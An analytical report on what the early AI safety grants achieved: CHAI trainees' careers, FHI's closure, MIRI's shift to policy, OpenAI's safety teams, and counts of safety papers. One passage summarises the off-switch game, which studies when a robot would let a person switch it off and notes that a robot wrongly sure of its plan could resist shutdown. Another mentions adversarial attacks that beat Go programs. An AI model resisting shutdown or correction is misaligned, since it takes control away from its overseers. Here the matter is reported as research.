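Ten more people who began between 2019 and 2021 still appear in the directory as students, although anyone who began in 2019 would now be in an eighth year. Of these 28 people, 23 were at the centre in autumn 2020. That is close to Russell's 25, so the record can be missing few students from that time, though it may be missing some who left earlier without a degree. CHAI's own accounts contain mistakes. Russell (2022) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report* that six students had completed doctorates in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc. Some entries are also out of date. CHAI still lists Kurutach at Cruise, although General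 Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

### What jobs they took

| Kind of post | First | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | 3 | 4 |
| Postdoc | 4 | 1 |
| Safety team at an AI company | 2 | 2 |
| AI company, other team or team not named | 3 | 4 |
| Other industry | 2 | 2 |
| Non-profit | 4 | 5 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Nine of the 18 now work mainly on AI safety, against eight of the 37 grantees. Excluding Filan and Gates, who run programmes for researchers and do little research themselves, lowers the figure to seven. Including Fisac and Watkins instead raises it to 11. Even seven of 18, or 39 per cent, is more than the grantees' 35 per cent under the most generous sorting. The comparison probably favours the trainees a little, because some of them finished only two or three years ago and have had less time to move to other work,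 and by then safety jobs were much easier to find than in 2015.

The five in non-profits work for FAR AI and METR, which test AI models for weaknesses and dangerous abilities; the Center for AI Safety; and MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research. None of the four existed when CHAI opened. Gleave founded FAR AI, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was in CHAI's first group of interns in 2017. So people who had passed through the centre created most of the non-profit jobs that its students later took. But Open Philanthropy has funded at least three of the four organisations, so these jobs are weak evidence that the field can support itself without its first large donor.

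### Five careers

Dylan Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in 2013 and turned towards AI safety while at Berkeley. In 2016 he and his advisers described a game in which a person and a robot share the goal of getting the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The robot has to work it out from her behaviour, and she has a reason to teach it. The paper came out that December, four months after Open Philanthropy's grant, so he must have done most of the work before the grant. If the early grants paid for any of it, the money probably came from Russell's 2015 award.

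His next paper, in 2017, was about when a robot would let a person switch it off. Let *u* be the worth of the robot's plan to the person. The robot's expected payoff is E[*u*] if it goes ahead and 0 if it switches itself off. If it leaves the decision to the person, its expected payoff is E[max(*u*, 0)], because a sensible person will stop it whenever *u* is negative. This is never less than the other two payoffs, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. A robot that is sure of *u* gains nothing by leaving the decision to the person, so, as Russell conceded in 2020, one that was wrongly sure could still resist being switched off. MIT hired Hadfield-Menell to start in July 2021. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person to join the faculty of a major university after a job talk about the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals.

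Jaime Fisac also began in 2013, and worked on keeping robots and drones from colliding with things. According to Russell, Fisac's interest in the centre's work began with a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and his colleague Anca Dragan taught in spring 2016, also before the grant. Fisac then joined CHAI's seminar and helped solve a version of Hadfield-Menell's game in which the person deliberately teaches and the robot takes this into account. After a year at Waymo, he became a professor at Princeton, where he works on robots that stay safe around people.

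Rohin Shah's change of subject was the sharpest. He began his doctorate in 2014 on the theory of programming languages, became convinced that building safe AI was important, and moved to CHAI in autumn 2017, in his fourth year. One of his papers there showed that a robot can learn what people want from how they have left a room. An unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, for instance, is evidence that they have been careful not to knock it over. He also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest that by 2020 had more than 1,700 subscribers and had summarised almost 1,500 papers. DeepMind hired him that year, and he works on its technical AGI safety team. CHAI probably did not persuade him that AI safety mattered, since he believed that before he joined, but it gave him advisers and colleagues in his new field without his having to start a new doctorate.

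Smitha Milli worked with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell as a Berkeley undergraduate. In 2017 the four published a paper showing that a robot that sometimes disobeys a fallible person serves that person better than one that always obeys. Milli began a doctorate that year, won one of Open Philanthropy's fellowships in 2019, and later held a postdoc that Open Philanthropy also funded. Milli now works at Meta on systems that interact with people, and has measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm on its users. Open Philanthropy funded Milli for longer than it funded anyone else in the roster, and the resulting research is mostly on present-day harms.

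Adam Gleave arrived from Cambridge in 2017. He and his colleagues trained software players to beat opponents that had learned by trial and error, and the trained players won by moving in ways that looked almost random. In 2022 the group used a similar attack to beat Go programs stronger than any human. Russell called the winning strategy silly, and no human player would fall for it. Both papers showed that a system can do very well in ordinary tests and still have serious weaknesses. Gleave finished his doctorate in 2023, after founding FAR AI, which later hired his fellow student Vael Gates.

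### Students on the 2017 university grants

Open Philanthropy named the professors who received its 2017 grants to Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal, but their students are hard to trace. The Berkeley money went to Dragan and Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher. Dragan was also one of CHAI's founding professors, and in his 2020 report, Russell credited CHAI with a paper that Dragan and Levine wrote with a student, Sid Reddy. So the trainees on the 2017 Berkeley grant can't be clearly separated from those on CHAI's grant.

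In Liang's group at Stanford, Jacob Steinhardt finished his doctorate in 2018. Aditi Raghunathan finished a few years later and now leads a group on robust machine learning at Carnegie Mellon. David Krueger was a doctoral student in Montreal when the grant arrived. He is now an assistant professor there and says he wants to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. It is unclear whether the grants paid any of the three, and Steinhardt and Krueger had been worried about advanced AI before 2017. These three are also the ones who come to mind, so survivorship bias is a risk here too. A proper count would need the names of everyone the grants paid.

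### Groups the trainees now lead

Four of CHAI's 18 former doctoral students are professors who lead research groups: Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Bajcsy. Two of the centre's former postdocs also lead groups, Mohan at Oregon State and Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California. Steinhardt, who leads a group at Berkeley, is counted here because FLI credited some of his doctoral research to Liang's 2015 award. That makes seven group leaders, or nine if the 2017 grants helped Raghunathan and Krueger.

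These groups have already trained others. Bıyık earned his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford in 2022, worked with Russell and Dragan at CHAI, and then started his own group, so he belongs to a third generation. Steinhardt was one of Hendrycks's advisers at Berkeley. According to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, Stephen Casper worked at CHAI and then began a doctorate with Hadfield-Menell at MIT. Julian Yocum went from Hadfield-Menell's group to a doctorate at CHAI.

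Only three of the nine groups, Hadfield-Menell's, Steinhardt's and Krueger's, have AI safety at their centre. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers that Sadigh had published since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, but most of her work is about robots and cars that infer what people want, which many roboticists study without considering AI safety. The small number of places is also a worry, because Casper, Yocum and Bıyık all moved between groups whose leaders had trained or taught one another. That is normal in a young specialty and shows that the funded groups left successors, but the people these groups recruited are not independent entrants.

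CHAI's students also trained others before they graduated. In the internship programme, which began in 2017, a doctoral student mentored each intern on a research project. One intern, Matthew Rahtz, said he left with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable", according to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019). Alex Turner, an intern from Oregon State, later returned as a research fellow and now works on alignment at Google DeepMind. Several interns, including Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, came back to do doctorates. A few months as an intern cost far less than a doctorate, so this may have been the most efficient training that the early money paid for.

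### Would they have ended up there anyway?

In its case for the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy hoped that more researchers would end up working on AI safety "than otherwise would have". The roster can't show whether that happened, because Berkeley has one of the best computer science departments in the world, and its AI doctoral students commonly become professors or join leading companies whoever advises them. Four professorships among 18 graduates would be unremarkable for any good AI group there.

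CHAI gives starting dates for 13 of the 18. Eight of them had started by autumn 2016, having applied the winter before, when there was no centre to attract them. If the grant changed the careers of these eight, it did so by changing what they worked on after they arrived. Three of the eight now work mainly on AI safety, as do three of the five who started later, but the numbers are much too small to compare.

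In 2020 Russell reported that Berkeley's AI admissions committee had seen a growing number of applicants mention CHAI in their statements, and that a record six new doctoral students had joined that autumn to work with him and Dragan. He gave no figures for the applicants, and several committee members belonged to CHAI. Applicants who want to study with Russell also have an obvious reason to mention his centre.

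Trainees who say what drew them to AI safety often name something other than CHAI. Filan was interested in effective altruism and had written a paper with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter in 2016 on machines that modify their own goals. Rachel Freedman, who began in 2019, had already started a student society at Oxford on existential risk. Steven Wang, a research engineer at the centre, became interested through the career guide of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity. Shah had decided on AI safety before he moved. But CHAI did draw in interns like Rahtz, and Russell and Dragan's teaching seems to have won over Fisac and Milli. Freedman's society met at FHI, which held the largest award of the 2015 round, so even an interest that predated CHAI could be partly due to the early grants.

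A fairer test would compare CHAI's students with classmates who entered Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI in the same years but had other advisers. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If one classmate in 20 now works mainly on AI safety, about one of CHAI's 18 students would probably have done so without the centre, which could then take credit for about eight of the nine who do. If the rate is one in four, it could take credit for four or five. Students choose their advisers, and those who already cared about AI safety would have chosen Russell, which would inflate these estimates. But the classmates could attend the same courses and seminars, so if CHAI influenced some of them, the comparison would hide part of its effect.

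### The fellowship that followed

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began to fund doctoral students directly, at any university. It chose eight from more than 175 applicants for the second class and set aside about $2,325,000 for them over five years, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. That is roughly $290,000 per student, twice the average project award in the 2015 round. It named 25 more fellows between 2020 and 2022, and funding for the four classes from 2019 to 2022 totalled about $7.5 million. Open Philanthropy also renewed CHAI's funding with nearly $12 million, partly so that the centre could train more students.

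The fellowship's design suggests that Open Philanthropy learned from its first grants, though it has not described the fellowship that way. Most of the 2015 money went to professors, who proposed projects and then often returned to their old subjects. The fellowship required no project and left students to work out which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy looked for strong students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, and it planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

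Selecting fellows for talent and interest did not guarantee that they would work on AI safety. Of the eight fellows in 2019, only Milli described research on aligning machines with people's values. Others worked on robustness, fairness or control theory. Aidan Gomez, who researched how to make neural networks much larger, later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

The fellowship's unsuccessful applicants are a better comparison group than the Berkeley classmates. Like the fellows, they had declared an interest in the long-term effects of AI, and the runners-up must have been nearly as strong. If the runners-up now work on AI safety about as often as the fellows do, the money made little difference to who entered the field. Open Philanthropy knows who they were, but it does not seem to have published what they went on to do.

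## Which funded groups survived

Most of the early money went to organisations, and organisations are easier to trace than students. The table follows six that received early grants.

| Group | Early grant | Later main funder | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | $1.5 million from FLI in 2015, for a strategy centre shared with Cambridge | Open Philanthropy | Closed in April 2024 |
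| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017 from Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy to about 2021, then mainly cryptocurrency donors | Open, but works mostly on communications and policy |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy in 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Open, with its last known large grant due to end |
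| AI Impacts | $49,310 from FLI in 2015 | Open Philanthropy and allied donors | Open and very small |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $111,757 from FLI in 2015 and about $1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2016 | Open Philanthropy to about 2020 | Open, but much reduced |
| OpenAI's safety teams | Part of $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 | OpenAI's investors and customers | Reorganised several times; most of the early leaders have left |

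The later funding of AI Impacts, CFAR's 2016 grant and later history, and the history of OpenAI's teams after 2021 are as commonly reported.

MIRI stayed open by finding new donors, while CHAI has stayed open because Open Philanthropy renewed its grant. FHI closed, but its people continued the work elsewhere. Only groups that no longer need their first donor are good evidence of whether the field can support itself financially.

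### Why Oxford closed FHI

FHI's strategy centre received the largest award of the 2015 round. According to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), the centre planned to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt to make AI safer in the long term. The University of Oxford expected the grant to make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI, but the university closed FHI less than nine years later.

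The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not close for lack of donors. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, with Open Philanthropy as its biggest supporter. Starting in 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, according to FHI's closing statement. At about that time, a donor offered to pay for Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, to extend his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The university's rules made the money so hard to accept that the project never happened.

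*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared more about ideas that might change the world and wanted to hire quickly. FHI's staff worked out that getting one small grant into their account had taken 308 emails, and they jokingly named that amount of administrative effort "the Oxford".

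The university also complained that FHI's staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the university's system, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, thought being uncooperative did it a lot of harm. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a 2015 grantee who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to the vice-chancellor for giving the institute more autonomy, which was badly received.

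By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent in 1996, with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to publish it. The university suspended him, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist. A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

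Nearly all of Ough's sources are former FHI staff or their friends, because the university gave him only a short, general statement. The staff's belief that Oxford deliberately stifled the institute is therefore based on only one side's account. It is more credible that the two organisations could not work together, because insiders also criticised FHI. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group in the same faculty, outlived FHI.

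Most of FHI's former staff kept working on related subjects. Toby Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

The clearest successor is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it within FHI in 2018. It replaced his earlier group at Yale and a programme that had started in Oxford in 2017. Open Philanthropy had funded Dafoe's research at Yale and then gave Oxford £323,646 to continue it at FHI. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre became an independent non-profit, so it did not close with FHI. The $1.5 million award helped to support FHI, but it did not start GovAI, since Dafoe began his work at Yale.

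### MIRI's change of work

Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research from the start. When it gave MIRI $500,000, its advisers agreed that MIRI's mathematical work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, according to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving machines human values, and kept it small partly because a larger grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

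Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains why the next grant was over seven times larger. An outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical, but the review persuaded it that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

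Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year implies that MIRI had a budget of about $2.5 million, but MIRI then spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. In 2020 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave MIRI another $7.7 million over two years, which would again have been about half of its budget. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder reportedly gave about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave several million more. MIRI did not need a formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025.

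MIRI no longer focuses mainly on the research that Open Philanthropy funded. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities. Malo (2024), who had recently become chief executive, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and thought governments had become more likely to act since ChatGPT. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By December 2025, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2025) described a communications team and a governance team working towards this goal, along with continued support for a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI changed its work in roughly the situation that Open Philanthropy's advisers had worried about, with deep learning advancing fast and little time left.

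MIRI has survived as an organisation, and much of its money came from people who did not fund the early grants. But a strict count of AI safety research would include only part of its governance team and none of its communications team.

MIRI's latest donors are also less independent than the cryptocurrency gifts suggest. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks an anonymous donor, about 50 people who had given around $5,000 or more, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. It also thanks "Dustin", presumably Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had funded grants to MIRI in 2016 and 2017.

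### CHAI, AI Impacts and CFAR

CHAI still works on AI safety, and it has kept its first donor, Open Philanthropy. The 2016 grant came to about $1.1 million a year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for students and postdocs. It renewed the main grant in 2021 and now lists the amount as $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year, a third of the $7 million a year that Russell originally hoped for.

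In April 2024, Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the 2021 grant without explaining why. CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. The three grants now total $17.7 million, so the change probably added about $600,000.

Some of the money that seemed to come from elsewhere was also Open Philanthropy's. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative hired machine-learning researchers to work with CHAI. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reproduces a 2019 notice of a $705,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to the initiative for this partnership. Open Philanthropy had already supported the same work in 2017 and earlier in 2019.

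CHAI's five-year grant from 2021 runs out in 2026. No later large grant is commonly reported, from Open Philanthropy or anyone else, so the centre's current funding is not publicly known. CHAI may be spending what is left of the 2021 grant, since universities often let research groups use grant money after the planned end date, or it may have an unannounced renewal. Whether the centre can continue without Open Philanthropy's funding remains untested after ten years.

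AI Impacts is a much smaller case of the same kind. After its FLI award ran out in 2016, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it a series of modest grants, and other donors close to effective altruism contributed. The project ran large surveys of AI researchers, the biggest with about 2,800 respondents. The $49,310 it started with probably brought the best return in the 2015 round, although later donors paid most of the cost of the surveys.

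CFAR teaches reasoning and does not do research. Its president, Anna Salamon, received FLI's award, and Open Philanthropy gave a larger grant in 2016, hoping that CFAR's workshops would lead able people to work on AI safety. CFAR was already a sizeable organisation and spent $920,000 in 2015, according to AI Impacts' survey of funding. Reportedly, Open Philanthropy made its last general grant to CFAR in 2020, and CFAR then shrank and held few workshops for several years before starting again on a small scale. Some attendees went on to work in AI safety, but CFAR chose participants who were already interested in such problems, so it is hard to say how many it recruited.

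### OpenAI's grant and its safety teams

The largest early grant paid for influence over an organisation that already had money. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, without tying the money to safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Holden Karnofsky took a board seat and agreed to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader arrangement.

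Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation building it would have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly such organisations. Its judgment of OpenAI's importance turned out to be very good. It also had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

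After Elon Musk left OpenAI's small board in early 2018, the company listed Karnofsky as a director alongside Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. It is much less clear what he achieved there. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changes. This anonymous account is weak evidence, though its claims are modest.

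Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review at the end of its three-year grant to OpenAI, to judge whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the risks of AI or whether the partnership was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an answer, and it did not renew the grant. Critics have since charged that the grant sped up AI development.

By then the researchers the partnership depended on were leaving. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several others left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021 and founded Anthropic, an AI company that presents safety as its purpose. Christiano left OpenAI around the same time. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his board seat in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025. Most of the personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 were now ties to people at Anthropic.

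OpenAI rebuilt its alignment work under Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI and then worked at DeepMind. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Sutskever and promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. Both men resigned within a year, and Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its members to other groups. Leike went to Anthropic. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team that October and, according to press reports, a small team called Mission Alignment in early 2026.

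OpenAI still employs safety researchers, including Sam Toyer, a former CHAI student. But its safety teams have depended on decisions by the company's management, which a funder without a board seat cannot influence. After Karnofsky left the board, Open Philanthropy came closest to such influence through Helen Toner, a former employee who joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board.

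### The gap that was due in 2018

FLI made its first 37 awards together, so most of them would end at about the same time. In February 2017 Seb Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" the next year, when the academic grants that supported FLI's grantees and FHI were due to finish. He estimated that the grantees would spend 37 per cent of their money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and 32 per cent later. FLI awarded $6.7 million, so the 2016 share was about $2.5 million. That was more than a third of the $6.6 million that Farquhar thought the whole field spent that year, so losing it could have seriously damaged the field.

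He did not think the gap was certain. FLI had just announced a second round, and he expected donors to find other ways to cover part of the loss. So he advised them not to pass up good opportunities in 2017 just to save money for 2018.

FLI's second round opened on time but was small. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* invited projects of up to three years, starting in September 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) named ten winners in July. The money was the last of Musk's $10 million, so the round brought in no new donor. The two largest awards, $276,000 each, went to Dafoe's governance programme and to Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist in Australia. Dorsa Sadigh, whom CHAI counts among its former students, received $250,000 as a new professor at Stanford. The smallest award, $78,289,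 went to the economist James Miller for a guide to utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants.

Only two of the ten, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon, had led projects in the 2015 round, and together they received $325,000. Evans's new project studied how to break a hard question into pieces small enough for people to answer, in the hope that this would help people supervise machines more capable than themselves. FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna explained that the first round had promoted diverse topics, while the second concentrated on the safety and strategy of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The second round therefore gave the first group of grantees little continued funding.

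The field as a whole never had a gap in funding. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative began to give out Tallinn's money in 2017, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, started the same year and made more regular grants from 2018. Open Philanthropy began its doctoral fellowships in 2018, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. That grant was slightly larger than all the early grants combined, though much of the institute's research is about national security.

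The gap may still have affected individual professors. Nearly all of the 2015 grantees received no grant in 2018, and most of those the 2015 round had drawn from other specialties now do other research. It is uncertain whether another three years of funding would have kept them in the field, since many had barely changed their subject while the money lasted. FLI did not say which 2015 grantees had applied again.

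### Who found independent money

Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the effective altruist funds, all part of the circle that had supported AI safety from early on, filled the funding gap. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had provided four-fifths of GovAI's listed donations, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Its share of CHAI's was about 95 per cent.

| Donor | CHAI, to June 2022 | GovAI, to July 2022 |
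|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Over $17.1 million | Nearly $3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | Nearly $780,000 | Over $600,000 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | Over $120,000 | Over $170,000 |

These totals leave out money that came through the universities or went to individual professors. When CHAI opened, Open Philanthropy noted that Russell already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and about $280,000 from DARPA. This funding was independent of the AI safety donors, but it came to only about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy later gave the centre.

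Leverhulme's money for Russell was part of a £10 million grant that the trust made at the end of 2015 for a new centre on the future of intelligence, as the Oxford Martin School reported in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*. Cambridge led the centre, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Russell at Berkeley and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. According to the announcement published by the Future of Life Institute, the proposal came from the Cambridge centre that shared FHI's $1.5 million award. This is the best early example of a charity outside the original circle of funders paying for work that the early grantees wanted to do. The new centre's interests went beyond AI safety research to include ethics and the effects of present-day AI.

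Companies have since provided far more money for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic pay their safety researchers with money from investors and customers. But Anthropic's first large investors came from the same circle as the donors. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and the team behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then a prominent effective altruist, led the second in 2022. Google and Amazon invested much more from 2023, for commercial reasons. Of the early grantees' successors, the safety researchers at these companies depend least on Open Philanthropy. But an employer can withdraw its support faster than a donor with a three-year grant, as the Superalignment team found.

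## How the field grew in papers, people and money

The people and groups that the early grants supported are now a small part of AI safety research. Whether the subject became a field depends more on everyone else, and on whether safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole. Researchers' counts of its papers, people and money all show strong growth, but they are based on different definitions of AI safety, and one definition can give a total several times larger than another.

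### Papers before 2020

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 on 11 topics. These included AI ethics, AI policy, fairness, privacy, robustness and value alignment, which means giving a system goals that match what people want. For each topic they adjusted the search terms until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant. They found a significant rise in research since 2015. Most of it came from interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does. Policy papers were almost absent until 2018. Papers on interruptibility, the subject of Armstrong and Orseau's paper on FLI's list for 2016, were still rare.

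This rise is weak evidence about the kind of research the early grants funded. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms", both older techniques, were each keywords on more than 700 papers. Much of this work was probably ordinary applied machine learning that mentions explanation or robustness. Juric and colleagues acknowledged that they had not read all the papers and that the number of places to publish had grown. They also noted that much interesting safety work appeared only on blogs or as preprints, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

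Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read the papers they counted for *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two databases for papers that combined words for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", which gave 2,666 results. They found 117 more by following the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the total, or 14 per cent, after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. The number of papers per year grew from 2016, which they assumed was partly due to the spread of deep learning. The most common danger in the 383 papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction.

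Neither count compares safety papers with all AI papers, which matters because AI research as a whole was growing fast in these years. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true increase was a little less than tenfold.) *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR, a deep learning conference, grew even faster, from 198 papers in 2017 to about nineteen times as many in 2025. A rise in safety papers that starts in 2015 or 2016 is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of the grants' effect.

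### The conference count of 2020–2025

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, solved this problem by measuring safety papers as a share of all papers. It covers 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. In AI research, conferences matter more than journals. Four of the ten are general machine-learning and AI conferences, three are about language processing and three are about ethics.

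A language model read the title and abstract of each paper and put it in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases. A newer version of the model then reread the candidate safety papers with longer instructions and dropped those in which safety was only a side issue, which reduced their number from 3,172 to 2,182.

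Silva's definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control, catastrophe and misalignment (pursuing goals that people did not intend). It is close to what FLI and Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage, and much narrower than the one Juric and colleagues used.

| Year | Papers accepted | AI safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
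| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The row for 2021–22 comes from subtracting the other years from Silva's totals.

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The total number of papers at the conferences grew 2.9-fold, so safety's share rose about 13-fold. The share grew most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent, and rose by almost as many percentage points the next year. By 2025 safety had slightly overtaken AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers that year and whose share had stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout the period.

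AI safety's share of AI research has clearly grown since 2020, which meets the fifth mark of a lasting field. No comparable figures exist for 2015 to 2019, but in 2020, five years after the 2015 round, only one accepted paper in 200 was about AI safety in this narrow sense.

### How far to trust the conference count

Silva checked the sorting by running a model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper, and on 85 per cent of second-stage decisions. Most candidates passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed there by chance. One of the two authors then judged the disagreements, and sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 second-stage cases. Sorting errors could change any year's total, but they would have to be far more common in some years than in others to produce a 13-fold rise.

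A more serious problem is that the definition depends on which systems researchers studied. Silva counted an attack on a large language model as safety research, but an attack on a narrow image-recognition model as reliability research. In 2020 there were few powerful language models to attack, so the same kind of research could fall outside the count that year and inside it in 2025 just because researchers had moved on to newer systems.

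Looking at interpretability avoids this problem, because Silva counted general research on how models work as safety research even when the models were tiny. The group of topics that is almost entirely interpretability grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to 417 in 2025, and its share of all accepted papers rose seven- to eightfold. The numbers for 2020 are small, but this suggests that well over half of the 13-fold rise would remain under a definition that treated old and new systems alike.

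Growth was very uneven across topics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attempts to make models misbehave) and training models to behave as intended made up 72 per cent of safety papers over the six years. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal agents, was MIRI's speciality and the kind of research that Open Philanthropy funded there. Its share of safety papers fell from 18 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, with about six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

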